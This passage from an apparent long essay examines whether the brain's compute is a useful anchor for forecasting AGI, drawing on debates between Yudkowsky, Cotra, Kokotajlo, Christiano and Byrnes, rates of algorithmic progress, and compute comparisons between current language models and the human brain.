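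Some experiments bear on whether ordinary questions need long chains of reasoning, which proofs of this kind don't show. Liu and colleagues describe a comparison by Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck (2025), in which a model used the same number of words on mathematics problems either to write one long chain or to write several short ones and vote by taking the most common answer. The long chain did better on four sets of problems, from school competitions to olympiads. On graduate-level science questions, other researchers found that voting stopped helping after a while, whereas longer reasoning kept improving the results until the model ran out of room for text. The two methods use roughly similar amounts of compute, so the gain comes from doing the work in sequence.

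Another result that Liu and colleagues cite suggests how much greater depth can reduce the computation needed. Among networks trained to control a simulated humanoid body, one with 8 layers of 256 units outperformed one with 4 layers of 4,096 units. If every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next, the number of multiplications per layer is the square of its width. On that assumption, and ignoring the input and output layers, the deeper network used 1/128 as many operations. This is only one task, though, and the wide network may have done worse because it was harder to train well, not because a wide network needs that many operations.

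The same pattern appears in puzzles. Hard Sudokus need long chains of deduction because each blank depends on others. In *Less is More*, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) trained a network with fewer than ten million adjustable numbers to improve its answer repeatedly, using each draft as input for the next. After training on variations of 1,000 puzzles, it solved about 87% of a set of very hard ones, while several large language models solved none. But the trained network can only solve this kind of puzzle. Its success shows that repetition can replace size on a narrow task with strict rules, but doesn't show that it can do so for everything people do.

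More steps don't always mean more serial computation. Diffusion models make a picture by removing noise over many successive rounds, but Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, these rounds add only a fixed amount of sequential depth. In practice, picture quality stops improving after a few hundred rounds, and some versions do nearly as well with four or fewer.

Even with chain of thought, current models use little of their hardware's serial speed. A model with 100 layers that writes 100 words a second runs 10,000 layers in sequence each second. That is about a hundred times the brain's 100 steps per second, but only a hundred-thousandth of the chip's billion clock cycles. Each layer involves several dependent steps, which somewhat narrows the gap with the clock rate.

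The reason is mainly economic. Operations on a chip are cheapest when many run in parallel, and engineers choose designs that keep the whole chip busy. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) argues for more serial models but acknowledges that they are close to the worst case for current hardware. The chip spends much of its time waiting for data and for instructions from another processor, and engineers can do little to shorten the wait as the chain of serial steps gets longer. A serial program that needs a tenth as many operations as a parallel one may therefore take longer and cost more to run. Liu and colleagues call for chips with faster clocks and less delay in moving data. Without such chips, developers who want to save money have a reason to use more compute than the minimum.

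*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (Nvidia, 2025) describes a language model with 12 billion parameters that was trained with most of its multiplications done at 4 bits. It performed about as well as the same model trained at 8 bits. Most of the arithmetic in a language model therefore needs no more precision than a synapse has, so the ability to do it at 32 bits gives a chip little advantage over a brain.

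Learning still benefits from precision. If a stored number can take only 16 values, a correction much smaller than the gap between two values is rounded away, and even a thousand such corrections, applied one at a time, leave the number unchanged. Nvidia's engineers kept a more precise copy of the numbers being adjusted, so that small changes could accumulate. They also rounded some quantities up or down at random, with probabilities chosen to make the result correct on average. Noisy synapses could work similarly. Over many repetitions, a synapse that makes a full-sized change one time in a hundred will behave like one that makes a hundredth of the change every time, though it may need more experience to learn the same thing.

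### How far the minimum falls

No one has measured how much the faster serial speed or greater numerical precision of chips lowers the minimum compute for general intelligence. The known savings come from tasks that suit chips, and range from nothing for a search that fits within a hundred steps to many orders of magnitude for long arithmetic. An average of these savings would mean little, because the overall saving depends on which tasks use most of the brain's operations.

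Suppose that half of the brain's operations go to work that a fast, exact machine could do with almost none, and the other half to work that is already parallel and rough, as much of vision seems to be. The machine would still need about half of the brain's compute. If it could eliminate 90% of the operations, it would need a tenth, and to need only a hundredth it would have to eliminate 99%. Computer engineers call this reasoning Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it can be sped up.

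Serial speed and precision can therefore greatly reduce the compute needed only if serial or exact methods can do nearly everything the brain does with less compute. The success of 4-bit training is evidence against this for precision, since it suggests that most of the work tolerates noise. The evidence is more favourable for serial speed, because longer chains of reasoning have repeatedly done better than parallel work with the same compute. But those experiments cover mathematics, science questions, puzzles and simulated movement, and the savings could be much smaller for recognising objects or understanding speech.

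Yudkowsky is right that serial speed and numerical precision both favour chips, and the minimum compute needed for AGI is very unlikely to be higher on a chip than on a machine built from neurons. His confidence that it is far lower rests on a judgement about how much thinking could be done in long chains of exact steps. Someone who thinks that most of the brain's compute goes into perception and memory could accept everything he says about neurons and transistors and still expect chips to lower the minimum by no more than a factor of two.

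## Why the first AGI's software may be better or worse than the brain's

The minimum compute for AGI is the amount the best possible program would need, but the people who build the first AGI will use the best program they know how to make. According to premise 4, we can't learn how good that program will be by measuring the brain.

### Two lines that cross

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, three factors set the date of AGI, and the least known is how much computing power AGI requires at each level of knowledge. The amount real researchers need is somewhere between two extremes. Researchers who know only how to change programs at random and keep the best ones might need more computing power than the world will ever have, while researchers with Yudkowsky's imaginary textbook from the future would need only a home computer.

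AGI becomes possible when rising computing power meets the falling amount required. Suppose the largest computers perform 10¹² FLOP/s today and become ten times as powerful every five years. The table shows when they would meet each of three hypothetical requirements.

| Requirement today (FLOP/s) | Fall every five years | Lines meet after | Compute where they meet (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Tenfold | 25 years | 10¹⁷ |
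| 10²² | Ten-thousandfold | 10 years | 10¹⁴ |
| 10¹⁶ | Tenfold | 10 years | 10¹⁴ |

If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, then in the top row the first AGI uses a hundred times as much compute as a brain, and in the other two rows it uses a tenth as much. The calculation doesn't use brain compute, only the height and slope of each line.

Yudkowsky illustrates why a trend's current level matters with a joke he calls Moore's Law of Mad Science, under which the minimum IQ required to destroy the Earth drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could work out the date of the disaster without knowing today's minimum. Similarly, a forecaster who knows how fast better methods reduce the compute needed for AGI can't predict when it will arrive without knowing how much compute it would need with today's methods.

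A defender of biological anchors would say that the brain gives a rough estimate of the compute AGI needs. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, an imaginary Moravec argues that evolution has no foresight yet produced general intelligence with about 10¹³ operations per second, so people with that much computing power shouldn't find it very hard to do the same. The character Eliezer replies that, by this reasoning, existing supercomputers should already do better at matching the vision and agility of spiders. Engineers had far more computing power than a spider has and still couldn't write equivalent software. According to Yudkowsky, supercomputers reached 10¹³ operations per second in 2008, about when Moravec had projected, but AGI did not follow.

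### Birds and aeroplanes

The history of flight is a better precedent for the defender. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Daniel Kokotajlo imagines a sceptic of the late 1800s who lists everything people don't understand about birds, including how they soar without flapping and how they steer, and adds that evolution took an enormous number of generations to produce them. An optimist answers that flying machines will arrive within a few years of engines that match the power-to-weight ratio of a bird's muscles.

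Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI, guessed before looking at any figures that the power-to-weight ratio of engines was the key variable for powered flight. He then found that the ratio for the engine of the Wright brothers' first aeroplane was close to that of bird muscle. Data an assistant collected on other engines of the period showed that the ratio had been improving for decades, and that powered flight came at around the time engines caught up with birds. Kokotajlo concludes that the Wrights' experiments and insights determined who invented the aeroplane, but not the decade in which it was invented.

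His explanation is that extra power makes the design problem easier, because more designs work and people need less insight to find one. With engines a hundred times as powerful for their weight, a crude U-shaped frame with a rotor on each tip would fly. Extra power doesn't necessarily rescue a particular bad design, and he says that Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have failed with any engine. If AGI is similar, developers could make up for poor software by using a larger network and training it for longer, and the first AGI might use ten or a thousand times as much compute as a brain.

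Kokotajlo also explains why the brain's sophistication doesn't count against this. Suppose a simple network ten times the size of a human brain, with ten times the training, would be enough for AGI. Evolution would still have produced the complicated brain we have. A brain ten times as large would need ten times the energy and wouldn't fit through the birth canal, and an animal with a childhood ten times as long would probably die before it reproduced. Engineers don't face these limits, so they can accept waste that an animal couldn't survive. So anyone who cites a remarkable property of the brain as a reason to expect AGI to take a long time has to argue both that AGI needs the property and that engineers won't find a way to supply it soon after they have enough compute.

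The flight analogy supports one half of premise 4 by showing how the first working machine can be much cruder than its biological counterpart. It weakens the other half because a measurement of the biological counterpart did give roughly the right date for flight, which Yudkowsky says brain compute can't do for AGI.

The precedent deserves more weight if compute matters to intelligence in the way that power-to-weight matters to flight. An aircraft has to generate enough lift to hold up its own weight, so physics connects engine power directly to flight. No known law connects FLOP/s to intelligence in that way. Forecasters also know the power of bird muscle far better than they know the compute of a brain. Other measurable properties of birds would have made bad anchors. For example, aeroplanes still use much more energy than birds do, so someone who expected flight only once engineers matched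 birds' energy efficiency would have predicted it far too late. Kokotajlo grants that someone in 1895 could have argued plausibly that energy efficiency and control were the real obstacles.

He calls the precedent weak evidence and says it would be stronger if flight turned out to be typical of inventions that have a counterpart in nature. Cotra has suggested comparing cameras with eyes and solar panels with leaves. His milestone for AI is the compute needed to train a network as big as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime, but he deliberately leaves "size" and "training time" undefined, so forecasters could reach quite different dates from it.

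### Old and new chess programs

Chess allows a more direct comparison of hardware and software, because people can still run the old programs. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Paul Christiano proposed testing an old program and a new one on both old and new machines. He suggested using the version of Fritz that won the 1995 world computer chess championship as the old program, because its programmers had presumably made the best use of the computers of the day. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a researcher named Hippke reports searching a large list of rated programs and finding no case of an old one running on a modern machine. The test therefore needed new measurements.

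Christiano reported in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that, with modern software, a team could have won the 1995 championship while spending about 50 times less on compute than the winner did. With modern hardware and the old software, it could have spent well over 1,000 times less. By this measure, hardware contributed more than software to progress in chess. Better software reduces the number of operations needed, while better hardware makes each operation cheaper.

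The result reverses if the target is the strength of programs from 2015, because reaching it requires new software. Christiano wrote that "you basically just can't scale old algorithms up to modern performance". Fritz improves with more computing power, but each further gain requires more of it than the last, and no realistic amount would bring Fritz level with a modern program.

Hippke also ran a modern program, Stockfish 8, at the speeds of old machines. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives its strength as about 3,400 Elo under tournament conditions. (Elo is the standard chess rating, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores.) It still reached about 3,000 at the speed of a home computer from 1997, the year IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Hippke estimated that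 Stockfish would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary processor on sale in 1994, and that good enough hardware for this level existed about ten years before good enough software, a gap of two or three orders of magnitude in compute.

Deep Blue, the first machine to pass a major human milestone in chess, therefore used far more compute than it needed to. Its builders didn't know how to write a program as efficient as Stockfish, but a supercomputer let them win anyway. The first AGI could also use far more compute than necessary. Chess is a narrow task, though, and a crude search of possible moves improves with almost any amount of extra compute, which may not be true of crude methods for general intelligence.

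Carl Shulman, who studies the future of AI, thought the comparison supported Christiano's view that much software work consists of adapting programs to larger machines. If so, new programs should lose much of their advantage on old machines. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, pointed out that Stockfish beats older programs even on equal hardware, as long as the machine has enough memory to load it. Programs that use neural networks fit Christiano's view better. *Measuring hardware overhang* reports that LC0, one such program, needs about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach 3,000 Elo on a slow machine from the 1990s. A programmer at that time would therefore have done better with the older method, even if they had known the newer one.

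### How much compute an algorithm can use

Mark Xu, an AI-alignment researcher, offered an explanation in the same comments. Adding compute improves each algorithm within a certain range, beyond which the returns fall steeply. A new algorithm may do slightly better than an old one with the same compute, but its greater benefit is that it keeps improving with more compute after the old one has stopped.

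For example, suppose one method stops improving after 10¹⁸ FLOP of training, and another, developed ten years later, improves until 10²⁴. With 10¹⁷ FLOP they might perform almost equally well, so a comparison there would suggest that ten years of research had achieved little. With 10²⁴ FLOP, the new method would reach a level of performance that the old one couldn't match with any amount of compute. How much compute better software saves therefore depends on the level of performance at which the methods are compared.

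Yudkowsky's account of the years before large neural networks took over fits this explanation. In 2007, the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films, averaged the output of 107 separate models. A developer today would ask why the team didn't use the same compute to train one larger model. At the time, wider networks helped little and researchers couldn't get deeper ones to work, so people with more compute had no standard way to get much better results from it.

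Xu concluded that if researchers keep finding new algorithms that can use the extra compute, performance will keep rising with compute, much as if one algorithm had worked all along. This favours forecasts based on compute. A forecaster could estimate how many operations AGI would take with 2020 methods, and then how many of those operations one operation with later methods can replace. If this ratio changes smoothly, the forecaster doesn't need to know which algorithms people will invent.

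Vanessa Kosoy, whose conditions for treating brain compute as a ceiling grew out of this discussion, found the smoothness suspicious. She asked why the relation between compute and performance would stay the same across very different algorithms. She also questioned whether the exchange rate means anything. If the methods of 2020 stop improving before they reach human ability, no realistic number of 2020 operations equals one successful AGI. As a past example, she asked whether a reasonable amount of extra compute could let the search methods of classic chess programs match AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. She also asked whether ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that replied with scripted phrases, could compete with the language model GPT-3 at any size.

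Kokotajlo replied that 10³⁵ FLOP would probably be enough to train an AI with transformative effects using the methods of 2020, and said that Cotra put the chance at 50%. Kosoy answered that she had asked what the quantity meant, not how much compute it would take. A number like 10³⁵ has a meaning if those methods would eventually succeed. Whether they would depends on the algorithms and can't be determined from the size of the brain. Xu conceded that the estimate might go wrong in the same way as a 1950 estimate in watts.

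Yudkowsky suspected that the methods of 2021 would not produce AGI. He expected a network with exactly the GPT design to level off not far beyond GPT-3, even at the size Open Philanthropy calculated for a human brain. Developers have since changed both the size of their models and their methods, for instance by adding chain of thought. We therefore can't infer from the progress of later models where the original design would have leveled off.

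### Running the forecast backwards

In her report, Cotra assumed that better algorithms halve the compute required for a task every two or three years. Yudkowsky thought she had modeled the wrong kind of change. Because researchers look for the cheapest and quickest route to their goal, he expected them to replace the method in Cotra's model with one that uses compute differently.

Yudkowsky tested Cotra's assumed rate of progress by applying it to the past. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, used the transformer design from 2017. At Cotra's rate, the compute needed would halve about once in those two years, so someone using only pre-transformer methods should have been able to match GPT-2 with about twice the compute. AlphaGo came about ten years after 2006, which allows three or four halvings, so a team with only the knowledge of 2006 should have been able to build a program that played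 Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute. But in 2006 researchers were only beginning to publish ways of training networks with several layers. Yudkowsky found both implications absurd.

Cotra replied in the comments that she defines the compute requirement for a task in a given year by imagining a team of good researchers, about as large as the one that built AlphaGo. The team has roughly two to five years and can spend as much as it likes on compute at that year's prices. The requirement is the amount of compute the team would buy for the cheapest plan it could make work. She thought such a team could have matched the GPT models a couple of years earlier with somewhat more compute, and AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more, though she was not sure of the exact ratios.

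This answers part of Yudkowsky's objection. His test confines people to old techniques, while Cotra's team starts with old knowledge and has years to add to it. With unlimited compute for experiments, a team in 2006 might have discovered how to train deep networks sooner than the field did. But the definition also makes the model hard to check, because the figure for 2006 depends on a guess about what the team would have invented, which Yudkowsky says nobody can predict.

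Cotra's report distinguishes between steady improvements and breakthroughs that make a practically impossible task feasible. The halving time covers only the steady improvements. If the transformer was a breakthrough, the test with GPT-2 doesn't refute the halving time, but it shows how much of the forecast depends on progress that the halving time doesn't cover.

### Measuring how fast the requirement falls

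In one early measurement, the training compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, or a factor of about 1.7 a year. Cotra's halving time implies a slower rate, a factor of about 1.3 a year. She chose it partly because she thought progress would be faster on narrow problems with clear scores, which large groups of researchers work on directly, than towards an AI that could transform the economy.

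More recent estimates for language models are much higher. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues of about 3 times a year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 two years later. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, also from research published in 2024.

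*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) places many models on a single scale of capability. Its central estimate is that the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability fell about sixfold a year. It divides a model's capability into a part due to training compute and a remainder, which it attributes to better algorithms. Among the most capable models, the remainder grew by about 0.3 units a year. Multiplying compute by ten adds about 0.39 units, so a developer using the old algorithms would have needed about six times as much compute to gain 0.3 units.

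The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1 (no progress) to 50 times a year. It depends heavily on the assumed benefit of compute. If multiplying compute by ten added only half as much capability, matching the same 0.3 units would take about 34 times the compute, and if it added twice as much, about 2.4 times. The central estimate rises to 9, with a range of 3 to 40, when the calculation follows the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models. The remainder includes everything that compute doesn't explain, so the estimate counts gains from better training data as algorithmic progress.

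The estimates also disagree because the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the amount of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. At the level of performance a transformer reaches with 10¹⁵ FLOP of training, all the innovations in the experiments together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 8. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten years of progress might reduce it by a factor of only 20, less than the factor of 32 that Moore's law would give for hardware over the same period. The usual estimate for the decade is a factor of 22,000, or about 2.7 per year. According to the paper, the estimates differ because the most important innovations save more compute as models get larger.

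Two changes account for most of the saving at the scale of the largest models in 2023. Replacing LSTMs with transformers contributed 72% on a logarithmic scale, and most of the rest came from a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. If the total saving were a factor of 10,000, for example, transformers would contribute a factor of about 760 and everything else combined a factor of about 13.

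This is good evidence for Xu's account, and he had cited the difference between LSTMs and transformers as an example. It also supports Yudkowsky's doubts about steady rates. If one invention accounted for most of a decade's progress, the yearly average is a poor guide to the next five years, which may or may not bring a comparable invention.

Small experiments can miss such inventions. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* identifies algorithms that kept appearing in successive families of published models and sorts them by whether their benefit depends on large amounts of compute. The researchers lacked the resources to test a full mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each input. Yudkowsky had used this design in 2021 as an example of how the cost of training might drop, though he doubted that it would prove useful.

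### Five years at different rates

Suppose, using invented numbers, that training an AGI with today's methods would take 10³² FLOP and that the largest training run anyone can afford is 10²⁶ FLOP. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If that continues, the largest training run would reach 10³² FLOP in a little under nine years.

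| Yearly fall in the requirement | Fall over five years | Requirement after five years | Lines meet after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times (Cotra's halving time) | 4 times | 2.5 × 10³¹ FLOP | 7.3 years |
| 3 times | 243 times | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 5.1 years |
| 6 times | 7,776 times | 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 4.1 years |
| 16 times | About a million times | 10²⁶ FLOP | 3.2 years |

The requirement after five years differs by a factor of more than 200,000 between the top and bottom rows. The brain is the same in every row, so measuring it could not show which requirement is right. A rate of 16 is well above most of the estimates, but it is within the range in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

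The rates come from tasks that existing models can already do. Once one developer reaches a level of performance, others know that it is possible and often know how to reach it, and they can train their own models on text from the leading model. The builders of the first AGI will have no such model to copy, so the compute they need may fall more slowly than the compute needed to catch up. The rates also describe training compute, but the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s should be compared with the compute needed to run a model, which can fall at a different speed.

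The dates in the table vary much less than the requirements do because both lines are steep, so a large error in the compute requirement can cause only a small error in the date. Raising the starting requirement a thousandfold, to 10³⁵ FLOP, delays the meeting point by about two and a half years at a rate of 3, and by less than four years even at Cotra's rate. The dialogue's Moravec defends himself with the same argument, saying that an error of three orders of magnitude is only ten years of Moore's law.

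That defence assumes that today's methods would produce AGI with enough compute, and that compute and algorithms will keep improving at these rates. If today's methods would not produce AGI however much compute they were given, the calculation has no starting requirement, and the date depends on when someone invents a method that would.

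## Present AI systems compared with the brain

Language models now do many things that only people could do a few years ago, and anyone who knows a model's size can work out how many operations it uses. This makes them the best evidence so far on whether capable software needs as much compute as a brain. The answer is very different for running a model than for training one.

### Running a language model

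A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce a token, it multiplies signals by its parameters (the numbers set during training) and adds up the results. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, so producing a token takes about 2 floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter.

Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral released in October 2026, is a mixture-of-experts model with 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, according to Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas para rivalizar com EUA* (2026). The news.at article *Mistral Large 4* gives 52 billion active parameters, citing the model card, and explains that each step uses four of the network's 128 "experts" plus one that is always on.

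Mistral's model has 49 billion active parameters, so each token takes about 10¹¹ FLOP. At 50 tokens a second, far faster than anyone speaks, it uses 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, about 1/200 of the central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the same number of active parameters, and *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* lists its speed as 78.1 tokens a second, so it uses 7.7 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or 1/130 of the central estimate. Carlsmith's mechanistic range for the brain runs from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Mistral's model uses half as much as a brain at the low end of that range and 1/20,000 as much at the high end.

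The speed of 50 tokens a second is arbitrary, so counting the operations in a whole task is more informative. Suppose a model writes 100,000 tokens, including its reasoning, to solve a problem that takes a person an hour. The model uses 10¹⁶ FLOP and the person's brain uses 3.6 × 10¹⁸, or 360 times as many. But if the model needs a thousand attempts to get one good answer, it uses 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is more than the brain uses.

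The rule of 2 FLOP per parameter leaves out the work of comparing each new token with the text before it. This work grows with the length of the text and can make up most of the computation when a model processes whole books. The rule also leaves out memory. Mistral's model must store all its parameters, even though it uses a twentieth of them at a time. At one byte each, they fill about 1,050 gigabytes, 44 times the memory of an RTX 4090 gaming card. Writing 50 tokens a second for one user would also require fetching about 2.5 × 10¹² bytes a second from memory, more than twice what that card can manage. According to news.at, every example in the model card uses eight graphics processors.

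Unlike the model, the brain controls a body and learns as it works. The model's parameters stay fixed once training ends. Dividing the brain's figure by the model's therefore overstates how much better the model's software is, even at tasks where the model matches a person.

### GPT-3 and the language areas

Steven Byrnes tried to make a fairer comparison in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). He was answering Jacob Cannell's suggestion that the brain spreads its knowledge over so many synapses because this saves computation. Byrnes reasoned that if that were right, the brain should do much more thinking per operation than GPT-3, which stores knowledge far more compactly.

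Byrnes assumed that a tenth of the cortex does the kind of linguistic and conceptual work that GPT-3 does. He estimated that the whole cortex performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so that tenth would perform 10¹³ FLOP/s and use 3 × 10¹² FLOP for a thought lasting 0.3 seconds. He compared the thought with one forward pass through GPT-3, which produces a token, plus one backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters. He estimated that the two passes together use 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP, a tenth as much as the thought.

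His figure for GPT-3 looks too low. The model has 175 billion parameters, so a forward pass takes 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP, and a backward pass usually takes about twice as much. The total is about 10¹² FLOP, which cuts GPT-3's advantage to a factor of three. Cannell made a similar correction in the comments. He counted 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP for the two passes and thought the whole brain might perform as little as 10¹³ FLOP/s. The language areas would then use only 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP in 0.3 seconds. He concluded that GPT-3 and the language areas use about the same amount of compute, given the uncertainty.

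He thought the brain used data and energy much more efficiently. By his estimate, the language areas perform 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP over a lifetime of learning, compared with 3 × 10²³ for training GPT-3, and they learn from hundreds of times less text. Byrnes didn't see why energy should matter. A chip that used a thousand times as much power as a brain would draw 20 kilowatts, which at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs $2 an hour, less than the minimum wage where he lives. Current prices support his view. Mistral charges $2.10 per million tokens of output for Large 4, so an hour of writing at 50 tokens a second costs 38 cents.

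The comparison assumes that GPT-3 and the brain's language areas do the same job. Cannell cited experiments in which the internal activity of language models helps to predict brain activity in people who are reading or listening. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which the visual cortex is a convolutional network, which applies the same small detector at every point of an image, but scientists have only invented networks that don't do this. They would still find similar features in similar layers of the cortex and their networks, and might wrongly conclude that the brain used their design. Comparing software efficiency also requires equal performance, and GPT-3 made mistakes that few adults would make. The comparison is decent evidence that the brain's language software isn't hugely better per operation than GPT-3, a program from 2020, but it can't show which is more efficient.

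### Training and a human lifetime

A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, or about 30 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. The table compares this lifetime figure with the compute used to train four language models. Epoch AI estimated the amounts for GPT-4 and Grok-3.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of a 30-year lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 |
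| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 38 |
| Grok-3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 460 |

So a model can use much less compute than a brain to run but much more to train. A higher estimate for the brain narrows the training gap. The researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) argues for about 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, because processes inside a synapse that are too slow to affect a passing thought can still affect what the brain learns. With 10¹⁴ synapses, that is 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or 10²⁶ FLOP over 30 years. Training GPT-4 took a fifth of that total, but training Grok-3 took nearly five times the brain's total.

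The compute a brain uses in one lifetime may understate the compute needed to train it. Some people say that evolution did most of the training, which would make the total larger by many orders of magnitude. Byrnes instead compares evolution to a programmer, and the genome to the code the programmer writes before training starts. Children learn Mandarin in a few years, for example, though no knowledge of it is in their DNA. One lifetime may also be too few for exceptional skills. Tens of thousands of children study the board game Go full-time for every one who becomes world champion, so producing a champion might take tens of thousands of lifetimes of compute. That matters to forecasters whose definition of AGI requires the ability of the best humans in every field, but not to those who require only ordinary competence.

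### Small models and a lot of text

Training a language model takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens it learns from. The 6 is the sum of 2 FLOP per parameter per token for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass. Solving for D gives about 300 billion tokens for GPT-3. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens.

Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in 330 million words in 30 years, or about 440 million tokens. GPT-3 was trained on about 700 times as much text, and Llama 3.1 on about 35,000 times as much. People also learn from their other senses. On Moravec's figures, each retina sends the brain about 10⁷ signals a second, or 10¹⁶ over 30 years (about 10⁹ seconds), which is hundreds of times the number of tokens in Llama 3.1's training text. But people who are blind from birth learn to speak and reason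 as well as anyone, so most of that visual data can't be essential to general intelligence.

A language model is much smaller than the brain but learns from far more text. The brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, about 2,000 times the number of active parameters in Mistral's model. Running compute depends only on size, so the model takes less compute to run than the brain does. Training compute depends on size multiplied by data, and the model learns from so much text that it takes more compute to train, despite being smaller.

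Developers have some freedom to exchange one for the other. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models and fitted a formula to the results:

prediction error = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

The 1.69 stands for the part of text that no model can predict. Making the model larger shrinks the middle term, and adding text shrinks the last one. DeepMind's Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. According to the formula, a model an eighth of that size could match it if trained on 20 trillion tokens. Training the smaller model would take a little under twice the compute, but running it would then take an eighth of the compute per token. A company that expects millions of customers will therefore prefer the smaller model. Evolution couldn't make brains smaller by adding data in this way, because an animal has only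 one lifetime in which to gather it.

Cannell thinks that performance depends mostly on total training compute, and that the brain can learn from little data because it behaves like a much larger model. The formula suggests that this can't be the whole explanation. Even if N is infinite and the middle term vanishes, matching Chinchilla still takes about 320 billion tokens, around 700 times what a person gets. This calculation extrapolates the formula far beyond the models that DeepMind trained, and it assumes that a model sees each piece of text once, whereas people can go over things again. Still, it suggests that people learn language by a better method than a transformer's, or start with useful structure from their genes, or both.

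Carl Shulman has also used this research to explain why training an AI takes so much more compute, relative to running it, than human learning does. Raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much compute as that engineer's brain uses in a year of work. For AI, the writer Holden Karnofsky put the corresponding ratio at several hundred million. Shulman argues that a network as large as the brain ought to learn for millions of years, but early humans would have died of other causes long before then. His figure is consistent with DeepMind's results, which imply roughly 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, 10¹⁴ synapses call for 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, and reading one every 0.3 seconds would take about 19 million years.

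Byrnes thinks this is partly true but doubts that it explains most of the gap. He believes the brain's information capacity is much smaller than its number of synapses suggests. People's skills also tend to level off with practice, which would be odd if they could benefit from millions more years of training. And he sees no reason why a rule for transformers should hold for the cortex, which he thinks learns differently.

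### Is any current system AGI?

If a current system were AGI, its developers could report how much compute it took, and forecasters would not need to estimate that from the brain. People now disagree about whether any system qualifies, mainly because of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026.

Much of the argument is about ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar environments, all of which humans can solve. The best model scored under 1% when the test came out in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that connects every model to the test. Astra scored 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the test. Astra also scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath,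 a set of research-level mathematics problems, compared with a best score of about 5% in July 2025.

The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. *AGI has arrived* (Expansión, September 2026) reported that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that it is. Ordinary work provides some evidence for the sceptics. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, September 2026) reported that people had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. A system that matched a skilled employee would presumably need less help. But the gap between Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 shows how much performance can depend on the software around a model, and that software can improve quickly.

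The definition of AGI affects how much compute it needs as well as when it arrives. In early 2023, the median estimate from 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was that, five years after the first demonstration of an AI that matches humans, running one would take 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Byrnes thought this was at least 3,000 times too high and suspected that the forecasters had a lower standard in mind. He wrote that a very large language model might pass the Metaculus test by brute force. But he was asking about a system that could invent new science and technology as well as John von Neumann did, and he was confident that this would take new ideas.

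The compute a brain uses in a lifetime was not an upper bound on the compute needed to train AGI, whether or not Astra is AGI. Training GPT-4 took about 20 lifetimes' worth at the central estimate, and hardly anyone considers it AGI. If Astra isn't AGI either, then even the 460 lifetimes' worth used to train Grok-3 was not enough to reach AGI with the methods of 2025. The low running compute of current models is harder to interpret. If a model with 49 billion active parameters were AGI, the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would not be a lower bound on the compute needed to run AGI. If such models still lack something, the missing part might take little compute, or it might be what the brain uses most of its operations for.

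### A more brain-like method

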